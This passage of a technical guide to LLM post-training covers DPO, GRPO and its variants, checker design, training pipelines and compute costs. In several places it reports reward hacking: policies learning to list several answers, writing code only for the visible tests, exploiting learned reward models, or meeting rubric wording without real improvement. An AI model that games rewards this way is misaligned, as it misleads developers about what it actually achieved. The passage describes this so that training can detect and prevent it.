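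If a reward model or language-model judge is available, the next step is to regenerate the pairs. In the simplest version, the current policy answers the prompts once more, the judge ranks the answers, and DPO runs on the new pairs. Full online training can bring much larger gains, as Meta's chat experiments showed, and refreshing the responses only every five or ten updates kept most of those gains. Before starting, the developer should check the judge against human preferences on a sample of the policy's new responses, because it may be much less accurate on these than on the old ones.

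GRPO with a reward model is worth considering when the differences between scores are reliable, because DPO pairs record only which response scored higher, not by how much. But GRPO hasn't consistently beaten online DPO in tests of chat models. The case for GRPO is stronger if the model will write out its reasoning before it answers, since Bhaskar and colleagues got their best chat results with GRPO in that setting. It is also stronger if the project will soon add tasks with checkable answers and needs to set up group sampling anyway.

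## Training a reasoning model on checkable answers

When a program marks the answers, GRPO reinforces whatever the checker accepts, so most of the preparation goes into the checker and the prompts.

### Writing the checker

Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) used three kinds of checker in *Reasoning Curriculum*. For mathematics, logic and tables, a program extracts the final answer from a fixed place, such as a box, and compares it with the known answer. For science questions with free-form answers, a language model decides whether the response and the reference answer mean the same thing. For programming, the checker runs the code and gives a reward only if every test passes.

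A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects, usually because of how the model wrote it. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoids most of these by using a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer is an integer. For example, one problem had the answer 11 − 2√6. In the rewritten version, the model is told that the answer has the form k − m√n and must give k + m + n, which is 19. Integers are trivial to check, but the rewriting lets in a few false positives, since a model that wrongly arrives at 10 − 3√6 also answers 19.

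Suppose the checker rejects a fraction a of correct responses and accepts a fraction b of wrong ones. At pass rate p, the average reward is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p

Let p be the probability that the model answers correctly, a the fraction of correct answers the checker rejects, and b the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. If the checker's errors are random, the gradient of the expected reward is (1 − a − b)∇p, which is smaller than ∇p but points the same way. With a = 10% and b = 2%, the gradient is 88% as large as ∇p. Estimates of it are much noisier on hard prompts. With the same error rates, if the model answers correctly only 1% of the time, more than two-thirds of the rewarded responses would be wrong.

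In practice, a checker's errors are usually systematic. If it accepts responses that list several candidate answers, or code written only to pass the visible tests, training makes such responses more common. The false-positive rate then rises during the run, so a rate measured on the starting model's responses stops being accurate. Before training, a developer should mark a few hundred responses by hand and try to fool the checker with empty answers, multiple answers and programs that exit early. During training, the developer should keep reading responses that earned the full reward.

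A rising benchmark score doesn't show that the checker works. Pang and colleagues cite experiments in which random or spurious rewards also improved mathematics scores.

Developers disagree about whether to reward format. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that gives one point for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Pang and colleagues reward only correctness, because format rewards can discourage exploration. But they had to start from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, since the base model didn't follow instructions well enough for the checker to find its answers.

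### Choosing prompts

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a prompt that it always or never solves. A developer can estimate pass rates by sampling, say, 16 responses per prompt, and drop the prompts with 16 correct answers. Dropping prompts with no correct answers is riskier, because a prompt with a true pass rate of 17% still has a 5% chance of producing 16 wrong answers. The model may also become able to solve these prompts later in the run.

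Some evidence supports moving from easier to harder prompts during training. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra weight on either easy or hard prompts. Emphasising easy prompts gave the fastest progress early in training, and emphasising hard ones did better later. By the end of training, emphasising hard prompts worked best on the difficult AIME 2025 competition, while emphasising easy ones was slightly better on two easier tests.

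Pang and colleagues found that a recipe that worked for Qwen3-4B barely helped Llama 3.1 8B. The recipe worked for Llama after they trained on medium problems before hard ones, but they also switched to the instruction-tuned model, so the order of the problems may not explain all of the improvement.

They also tested the order of subjects. Their full recipe has a short SFT stage, then reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, then on six domains together. Qwen3-4B averaged 61.3 with this recipe, 57.7 without the mathematics stage and 55.1 with neither early stage. The mathematics stage lowered the programming scores, which recovered once training included programming prompts.

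### Choosing the group size

As Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) state in *F-GRPO*, the probability that a group contains both correct and wrong answers, and so gives a signal, is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

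A larger group is more likely to give a signal but requires more responses. At a pass rate of 1%, a developer has to generate an average of 101 responses for each group that gives a signal with G = 2, 104 with G = 8 and 135 with G = 64. This supports Wu and colleagues' argument that large groups don't find rare correct answers more efficiently, although they help when prompts are scarce.

If most pass rates lie between 10% and 90%, a group size of 8 to 16 gives a signal on most prompts. If many are near 1%, using easier prompts or a better starting model will usually help more than raising the group size to 64.

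### Clipping, KL and length limits

Three published runs used very different settings:

| Setting | DeepSeekMath-RL | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7B, after SFT | 671B base model | 32B base model |
| Reward | Reward model | Rules | Rules |
| Group size | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| Responses per update | 1,024 | 512 | 512 |
| Updates per batch of responses | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| β | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0 |
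| Longest response, in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 | 20,480 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The DAPO team dropped the KL penalty because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. DeepSeek kept a small penalty but weakened it by replacing the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates.

Clipping matters when a run makes several updates per batch. The clipping limit, ε, is usually 0.2, but DeepSeek used 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. At that setting, the lower bound (1 − ε = −9) never applies because a probability ratio can't be negative, and the upper bound (1 + ε = 11) affects only tokens that have become more than 11 times as likely. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a low ε can cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a high ε can make training unstable.

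The limit on response length should be high enough for the reasoning the developer hopes to see. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit after 8,200 updates, accuracy and response length both rose sharply. Developers should therefore track how many responses hit the limit.

### What to watch during the run

Training reward is a poor guide to progress. The DAPO team found that it rose steadily in most experiments, but its final value often correlated little with accuracy on held-out problems. Measuring held-out accuracy requires repeated sampling because the tests are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the team averaged the results of 32 attempts at each.

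If entropy falls quickly, the responses in a group become nearly identical and exploration stops, a failure known as entropy collapse. The model starts to repeat itself or write gibberish if entropy rises too far. DAPO reports its best results with a slow rise in entropy.

Response length usually grows as a model learns to reason, but it can level off or fall for long periods in a healthy run. A plateau or drop is more worrying if held-out accuracy falls too.

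The share of groups without a signal should be split into all-correct and all-wrong groups. A rise in all-correct groups means the model needs harder prompts. A rise in all-wrong groups on the same prompts suggests that the policy is deteriorating or that the checker no longer recognises its answers.

### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test that the reinforcement learning data didn't cover.

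A year later, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without SFT, using only rule-based rewards for mathematics, programming and logic. The team avoided learned reward models because, in large-scale reinforcement learning, the model being trained tends to exploit their flaws. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 updates. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 attempts. As its solutions grew longer, it learned to check its work and try alternatives.

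R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages. The first was SFT on thousands of examples with readable, conversational reasoning. The second was GRPO with rule-based rewards and an extra reward for writing in the right language. The third was SFT on about 800,000 samples, a figure from the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), including the model's own best answers and general writing. The last was GRPO on both reasoning and general prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores after each stage:

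| Test | R1-Zero | First SFT | First GRPO | Second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

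The small first SFT stage made the model better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics than R1-Zero. GRPO recovered most of the loss on AIME, but the final model still scored 9.3 points below R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese competition.

The last stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points. It used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the final 400 of its 1,700 updates, because longer use led to reward hacking. DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the helpfulness pairs using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, so some of the gain may reflect what language-model judges score highly.

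### What DAPO changed

The DAPO team first ran plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and reached 30% on AIME 2024, although DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base model. The team then added these changes one at a time:

| Change | Failure it addresses | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30% |
| Ignore responses that hit the length limit | Punishing sound but unfinished reasoning | 36% |
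| Raise the upper clipping limit to 1.28 | Entropy collapse | 38% |
| Penalise very long responses gradually | Sudden penalties at the limit | 41% |
| Give every token in the group equal weight | Weak penalties on long, poor responses | 42% |
| Replace groups without a signal | Shrinking effective batches | 50% |

The final system beat DeepSeek's result with half as many training steps. Each change was added to the earlier ones, so the table doesn't show the effect of any change alone.

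Clipping makes it hard for rare tokens to become common. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 on one batch, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The rare token needs about 22 batches to reach 0.5 with that limit, and about 16 with a limit of 1.28. The team left the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it would let training push some tokens' probabilities close to zero and make the model's samples less varied.

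The gradual length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to −1 at 20,480. A correct response of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a wrong one of normal length scores −1. Weighting every token equally addresses the length bias that Dr. GRPO also targets. DAPO found that this added little accuracy but made training more stable.

DAPO replaces groups that provide no training signal by sampling more prompts until every group in the batch contains both correct and incorrect responses. This requires generating more responses, but the run reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates.

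*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's sampling discards most hard prompts, because a fixed-size group of responses rarely includes a correct one, and that training then concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. It instead varies the number of responses so that hard prompts get more attempts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's sampling but gives rare correct answers to hard prompts a larger advantage, a change that takes fewer than 30 lines of code.

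### GSPO and mismatched probabilities

Training very large models with plain GRPO can also collapse. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that they often could not reverse such collapses at Alibaba, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings. They attribute the problem to GRPO's token-by-token probability ratios. Each ratio uses only one sampled token, which adds noise that builds up over a long response.

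The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. After one update to a 48-layer Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response were different, so a token's probability could change sharply even though the policy had changed little. The team first fixed this with Routing Replay, which stored the old policy's choice of experts and reused it when computing the ratios, but this used extra memory and communication.

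Their later method, GSPO, gives the whole response a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

s_i = ( π_θ(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) )^(1/|y_i|)

Clipping then applies to whole responses. Averaging makes the ratios vary much less, so the limits are far tighter, at 0.9997 and 1.0004. GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it learned faster in the team's comparison and didn't need Routing Replay. Alibaba used it to train later Qwen3 models.

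The exact correction for stale data is the full probability ratio, without the root, although Zheng and colleagues present GSPO's ratio as the theoretically correct one. When GSPO's ratio is at its upper limit of 1.0004, the full ratio is about 1.5 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 55 for one of 10,000. Like GRPO, GSPO therefore introduces some bias to reduce noise.

A token's probability can also differ between sampling and training when the weights are identical. Developers usually generate responses with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as Megatron. Differences in numerical precision between the two programs slightly change the probability each computes for the same token. If the developer divides the training program's probability by the sampling program's, the ratio differs from 1 before any update.

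Implementations usually recompute the old probabilities in the training engine, so that the ratio starts at exactly 1. But the responses still come from the sampling engine's distribution, so even the first update is slightly off-policy. A further correction multiplies each token's contribution by its probability in the training engine divided by its probability in the sampling engine. A token with probability 0.01 in the training engine and 0.02 in the sampling engine then counts half as much. Capping this weight stops a few tokens from dominating the update.

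Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO could use the sampling engine's probabilities directly, because small errors average out over a response. They offer this as an intuition and don't test it. If each token's log-probability were off by a random 0.02, the average over 1,000 tokens would typically be off by about 0.0006, which exceeds GSPO's clipping limits. The idea is safer when responses are longer or the sampling and training engines match more closely.

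### Collapse in agents that use tools

GRPO is especially unstable when it trains agents that search the web or run code. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5 models that answer questions with a search engine. At first, the reward rose while the probability of correct responses stayed flat. From about update 60, that probability fell slowly even though the reward kept rising, which is a form of likelihood displacement. After about update 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

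One cause is that wrong answers often begin with a good search. By update 140, about 60% of the wrong responses in one run began with a search that retrieved the same documents as the first search in a correct response. GRPO penalises the good search along with the later mistake. As the model becomes less confident, the wrong responses produce larger gradients, which lower its confidence further. Search results make this worse, because they are text the model would not have written itself.

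Entropy rises before this collapse, so a developer who watches only for falling entropy, a sign of the failure that DAPO addresses, would miss it. The average log-probability of correct responses gives an earlier warning.

Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when a search or answer becomes less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. Compared with plain GRPO, average scores were higher by a relative 45% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The margins are this large partly because plain GRPO did so badly.

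Other researchers blame the collapse on mismatched engines. Deng and colleagues reply that the mismatch doesn't explain why PPO stays comparatively stable in the same setting. Both problems could contribute, so it makes sense to fix the mismatch first and then check whether correct responses are still becoming less likely.

### Whether training adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

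*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when each model had only a few attempts per problem, but the base models did better when given many. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what such training can achieve, whereas imitating a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning.

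Other studies have found similar results. In 2024, Shao and colleagues found that GRPO improved majority votes but not pass@k. They thought pass@k might not have improved because they used a narrow set of questions and simple sampling. Yu and colleagues found that GRPO's pass@256 was lower than the base model's on two of three mathematics tests.

Training can raise accuracy on a single attempt while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 99% but lowers the second to 0.1%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 49.6%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%.

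By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. This is plausible because training on easier problems might raise a one-in-a-million pass rate to 1%, and then about 15% of groups of 16 sampled answers would contain a correct one. Plyusov and colleagues also cite studies in which long or carefully scaled training expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

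Their own experiments with Qwen2.5-7B show that the answer depends on the training recipe. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent:

| Training | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9 / 70.5 | 9.3 / 70.7 |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 36.2 / 75.0 | 18.0 / 67.3 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 37.3 / 64.1 | 17.1 / 55.9 |
| GRPO, G = 32 | 39.2 / 70.1 | 17.7 / 61.7 |
| GRPO, G = 8, lower learning rate | 37.8 / 69.2 | 16.4 / 57.9 |
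| GRPO, G = 8, with KL penalty | 37.2 / 72.0 | 19.4 / 60.0 |
| F-GRPO, G = 8 | 38.6 / 70.3 | 19.2 / 63.3 |

Groups of eight reduced pass@256 the most. Plyusov and colleagues explain this by the probability that a group gives a signal but misses a rare kind of correct solution. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and uses an unusual correct method in one response in 20. The probability is then 0.45 for groups of two, 0.66 for eight and 0.19 for 32. Groups of two often give no signal, and groups of 32 usually include the unusual method. With groups of eight, training often reinforces the common methods and makes the unusual one less likely.

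The proposed remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies the advantages by (1 − p̂)^γ, where p̂ is the share of correct answers in the group and γ is usually 0.5. This gives less weight to problems the model already solves. On mathematics, with groups of eight, F-GRPO raised pass@256 by 6.2 points over ordinary GRPO, but lowering the learning rate raised it by 5.1, so much of F-GRPO's gain on mathematics may come from smaller updates. The KL penalty raised it by 7.9 points, which is a reason not to set β to zero in every case.

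Some of the trained models beat the base model's pass@256 on mathematics, so training doesn't always lower it, but none in the table did so on the other tests. Pass@256 is also an imperfect measure of ability. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A base model with more varied answers benefits more from lucky guesses.

The evidence suggests that ordinary GRPO runs mostly make a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it doesn't show that GRPO can't teach new abilities. Higher pass@1 is valuable either way for a product that gives one answer. Lost variety matters more if the model will later search over many attempts or go through further reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce what the model still samples.

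### Answers that are only partly checkable

Many tasks have several requirements. A program may pass some tests and fail others, and a report may cite its sources correctly but omit a key risk. A developer can reward a response only when it meets every requirement, or give it a reward proportional to the share it meets.

In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) show the weakness of each choice with a small programming task. A policy fills in the blanks of a FizzBuzz program, which prints one word for multiples of one number, another for multiples of a second, and both for multiples of both. The checker runs the program on the inputs 1 to 60. With an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO never learned the task reliably in 512,000 attempts, because incomplete programs received no reward. When the reward was the share of inputs handled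 correctly and the divisors were 3 and 11, programs eventually passed 98% of the checks on average. But they had a 0.03% chance of correctly handling the input 33, the only one that needs both words.

A method called POLPO ranks one response above another only if the first passes every check that the second passes and at least one more. It leaves other pairs unranked. It then applies a ranking loss to DPO's implicit rewards, which reduces to DPO's loss when there is only one comparison. POLPO learned the task in all five runs for each of three pairs of divisors, using about 100,000 programs on average. It also beat GRPO with either reward on two sets of real programming problems.

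For writing or advice, a developer can replace the tests with a rubric, a list of specific criteria that a judge model marks one by one. A rubric for medical advice might require the response to name the main side effects and say when to see a doctor. Marks on specific criteria are easier to audit than one overall score, and a program can check any criterion that doesn't need judgement, such as a word limit.

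Judge errors make an all-or-nothing reward unreliable. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of satisfied criteria, a perfect response passes all ten criteria about 60% of the time. Rewarding the share of criteria met reduces the effect of each error, but it can hide a criterion that the policy never meets, as in the FizzBuzz example, so the developer should plot each criterion separately. The policy can also learn to satisfy the wording of the rubric without improving the response, so people still need to read samples.

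A single score from a reward model brings another difficulty, because one unusual score can distort a whole group. Suppose four responses score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0. GRPO can replace these scores with their ranks, 1 to 4, before computing the advantages:

| Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.63 | −1.34 |
| 0.2 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 0.3 | −0.53 | +0.45 |
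| 5.0 | +1.73 | +1.34 |

If advantages are computed from ranks instead of raw scores, a top score of 0.4 has the same effect as a top score of 500. This helps when the reward model sometimes gives absurdly high scores, although the response with the absurd score still ranks first. But ranking, like dividing by the standard deviation, can turn tiny random differences into large advantages. A developer can reduce this by scoring some responses several times to measure the noise, then treating differences smaller than the noise as ties.

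## Using both in one pipeline, and what it costs

A developer can use both DPO and GRPO in one pipeline. Many open recipes use SFT, then DPO on stored preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), often with GRPO.

SFT comes first because GRPO learns only from prompts that the model sometimes answers correctly, in a form the checker can read. SFT gets the model to that point and also gives DPO a sensible reference model. DPO then improves qualities that no checker can score, such as tone. RLVR usually comes last because it costs the most and can only reinforce answers the model already samples, so it makes sense to start from the strongest model available.

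More SFT doesn't seem to replace RLVR. NVIDIA's 2025 report *Nemotron 3 Nano* compares a model that had RLVR after about three passes over the SFT data with one that had about five passes and no RLVR. The RLVR model was at least as accurate in every domain tested.

### Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave RLVR its name and ran it after DPO. They started from Llama 3.1 base models and used about 940,000 prompts for SFT. They then applied length-normalised DPO, followed by RLVR on about 30,000 prompts. Half of these were mathematics problems and half were instructions that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The RLVR stage used PPO with a value network, so Tülu 3 is a precedent for the order of the stages but not for GRPO. The average scores after each stage were:

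| Model size | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO produced most of the gain at every model size. RLVR mainly improved the skills it trained. It raised the 8B model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6. The 405B model's MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 after DPO, then rose to 67.3 after RLVR. The 8B model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 after DPO and to 85.5 after RLVR.

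In a side experiment on GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR directly on an SFT model. This run reached the same training reward as the one that started from a DPO model, but it moved further from its starting point. Starting from a stronger model usually gave better test scores.

### Olmo 3's four pipelines

Ettinger and colleagues made a fuller comparison using the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model. They ran the RLVR stage for 1,000 updates on mathematics, programming, instruction following and chat, using a version of GRPO with no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation.

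| Test | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | SFT + DPO + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| AGI Eval (exams) | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
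| HumanEval+ (programming) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Average | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

The full pipeline beat SFT on all ten tests, but individual stages lowered some scores. DPO lowered IFEval by 2.0 points. RLVR straight after SFT lowered GPQA by 3.1 points and BigBenchHard by 0.9. RLVR after DPO lowered AIME 2024 and both programming tests by 1.4 to 1.7 points, although the RLVR prompts included mathematics and programming.

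DPO alone raised the average by 2.6 points, RLVR alone raised it by 1.8, and DPO followed by RLVR raised it by 4.0, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains. RLVR therefore added 1.4 points after DPO, compared with 1.8 after SFT. DPO was still the better starting point because the final average was higher.

Ettinger and colleagues found that the DPO model often started ahead and stayed ahead on tests that reinforcement learning didn't improve, such as AlpacaEval. On tests that it targeted directly, such as the OMEGA mathematics problems, the DPO and SFT models reached about the same score. On AIME 2025, where the DPO model had little room to improve, the SFT model nearly caught up.

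They also measured pass@k on AIME for up to 32 attempts. The DPO model's responses had lower entropy than the SFT model's, but it solved more problems at least once. Reinforcement learning often turns occasional successes into reliable ones, so they argue that the DPO model gave it more successes to reinforce. But reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2025 score by 1.5 points when it started from the DPO model and by 4.8 when it started from the SFT model, the opposite of what we would expect if they were right. A longer run might have used more of the DPO model's potential.

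The scores come from only one run, which matters most for GPQA. That test accounts for a third of the full pipeline's lead over SFT and RLVR. The released 7B model went through the same three stages, and its GPQA score fell from 48.6 after DPO to a three-run average of 46.2.

The DPO checkpoint with the best scores isn't always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. For the 7B chat model, limiting response length during DPO lowered the DPO scores but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that a concise model makes better use of the 8,000-token limit on responses. Reinforcement learning can also undo some of the gains from DPO. The 32B chat model's AlpacaEval score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 with DPO, then fell to 59.8 after reinforcement learning. Its AIME 2025 score rose at both stages, from 8.2 to 23.3 and then to 57.9.

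Several questions remain open:

- **Larger models.** The four-way comparison covers only the 7B model. The team trained its 32B models with DPO and then RLVR, without a version that skipped DPO.
- **The reverse order.** None of the four pipelines ran DPO after RLVR, which might repair losses in chat. NVIDIA did put preference training last in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), after two stages of reinforcement learning on other tasks, but it used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than DPO.
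- **Equal budgets.** The pipeline with DPO had more training in total. Extra RLVR might have closed some of the gap, since the 32B reasoning model was still improving when its run ended after 2,300 updates.

### Counting the operations

A common approximation is that a model with N parameters needs 2N arithmetic operations per token for a forward pass and 4N for a backward pass. For responses of L tokens, this gives:

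| Step | DPO, one stored pair | GRPO, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the responses | – | 16NL |
| Forward pass of the policy | 4NL | 16NL |
| Backward pass of the policy | 8NL | 32NL |
| Forward pass of the reference model | 4NL | 16NL, or none if β = 0 |
| Total | 16NL | 80NL, or 64NL if β = 0 |

Without a reference pass, GRPO takes 8NL of compute per response, the same as DPO with a reference pass. The fourfold difference comes entirely from GRPO using eight responses per prompt and DPO using two. GRPO with groups of two would take 16NL per prompt, and online DPO that samples eight responses and trains on two of them would take 32NL.

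Reasoning makes the difference much larger because the responses are longer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a DPO pair of 500-token chat replies takes about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations. A GRPO group of 10,000-token solutions takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, or 80 times as many. A length of 10,000 tokens is realistic, since Ettinger and colleagues report an average of 14,628. These estimates ignore prompts and attention, which takes more operations per token as the text gets longer.

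The DPO total excludes the compute for making and labelling the pairs. If a 32B model writes the chosen response and a 0.6B model the rejected one, generating a pair for a 7B policy adds about 9NL. If a 70B judge then reads both responses once, that adds another 40NL, more than the training itself. But a developer does this work only once and can reuse the pairs for every learning rate and every later model. GRPO has to generate new responses in every run. Its total excludes the compute for grading them, and another 16NL if the training engine recomputes the old policy's probabilities.

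### From operations to GPU time

Generation is much slower than the operation count suggests. The GPUs have to read the model's weights from memory for every new token, whereas in training they process all of a response's tokens at once. In a benchmark by Ettinger and colleagues, generation used only about 1% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic speed, even after engineering changes had more than tripled its throughput. Pretraining their 7B model used about 43%.

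At those rates, the 16NL of generation in the table would take about 14 times as long as the 48NL of training. The team also estimates about 14 times as much computing for generation as for training for the 7B reasoning model, and about five times as much for the 32B model. The close match for the 7B model is partly luck, because the benchmark and the pretraining run used different GPUs.

Tülu 3 reports measured compute, though for PPO rather than GRPO. DPO took 80 GPU-hours for the 8B model and 1,216 for the 70B model, while the RLVR runs took 520 and 2,880. Lambert and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO on the same preference prompts. PPO took about 56 node-hours to DPO's 4 and scored slightly lower on average, though they hadn't tuned PPO or its reward model much.

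Memory requirements differ too. With the Adam optimiser, a typical setup needs 16 bytes for every parameter it trains and 2 bytes for every parameter in a frozen copy. For a 7B policy:

- **DPO** needs about 112 GB for the policy, plus 14 GB for the reference model unless its log-probabilities are cached.
- **GRPO** needs the same 112 GB, 14 GB for each copy of the model that generates responses, and 14 GB for a reference model if β is above zero. It also needs space for intermediate results from every unfinished response, which grows with length.
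- **PPO** needs everything GRPO does, plus about 112 GB for a value network of the same size.

These figures exclude the temporary memory that training needs for each batch. In DPO, a developer can reduce this memory by running the chosen and rejected responses through the model separately, as Lambert and colleagues did, with almost no effect on the training loss. If a GRPO run uses a language model as a judge, the judge's weights also take up memory. Ettinger and colleagues scored chat responses with a 32B model, which takes up 64 GB.

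### The growth of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning used to be a small addition to pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares the GPU-hours spent on each for three models. The table adds Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, calculated from the running times and GPU counts that Ettinger and colleagues report:

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
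|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | 0.05 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (2025) | 1.04 million | 0.14 million | 0.13 |
| Beam, from Reflection (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines (November 2026) | 0.11 million | 0.44 million | 4 |

Lambert took the figures for Beam and Inkling from the companies' announcements. Thinking Machines didn't give the number of GPUs it used for pretraining, so Lambert estimated that entry. He also notes that GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because generation uses GPUs inefficiently.

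Part of the growth comes from longer tasks. Lambert cites data from Microsoft AI in which the median attempt took 7 minutes for a mathematics or science problem and 93 minutes for a software engineering task, which involved 249 turns. Grading by language models and monitoring the model's reasoning also increase the cost.

### Specialist teachers and on-policy distillation

Training one model on many skills in sequence often improves one skill but weakens another. In 2026, several developers began training a specialist model for each skill and then merging the specialists into a single model. This method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), and Lambert says Xiaomi introduced it with MiMo-V2-Flash.

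*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages. The first is SFT. Next, the team uses reinforcement learning to train specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming, search and safety. Finally, the general model (the student) answers prompts itself, and the specialist for that kind of prompt (the teacher) scores each token with the advantage

A_t = log( π_teacher(y_t | x, y_{<t}) / π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) )

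If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.10. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the advantage is −2.30. GRPO usually gives every token in a response the same advantage, whereas here the advantage can be positive for one token and negative for the next. By default, Xiaomi adds a multiple of an outcome-based advantage, such as GRPO's, to this per-token advantage.

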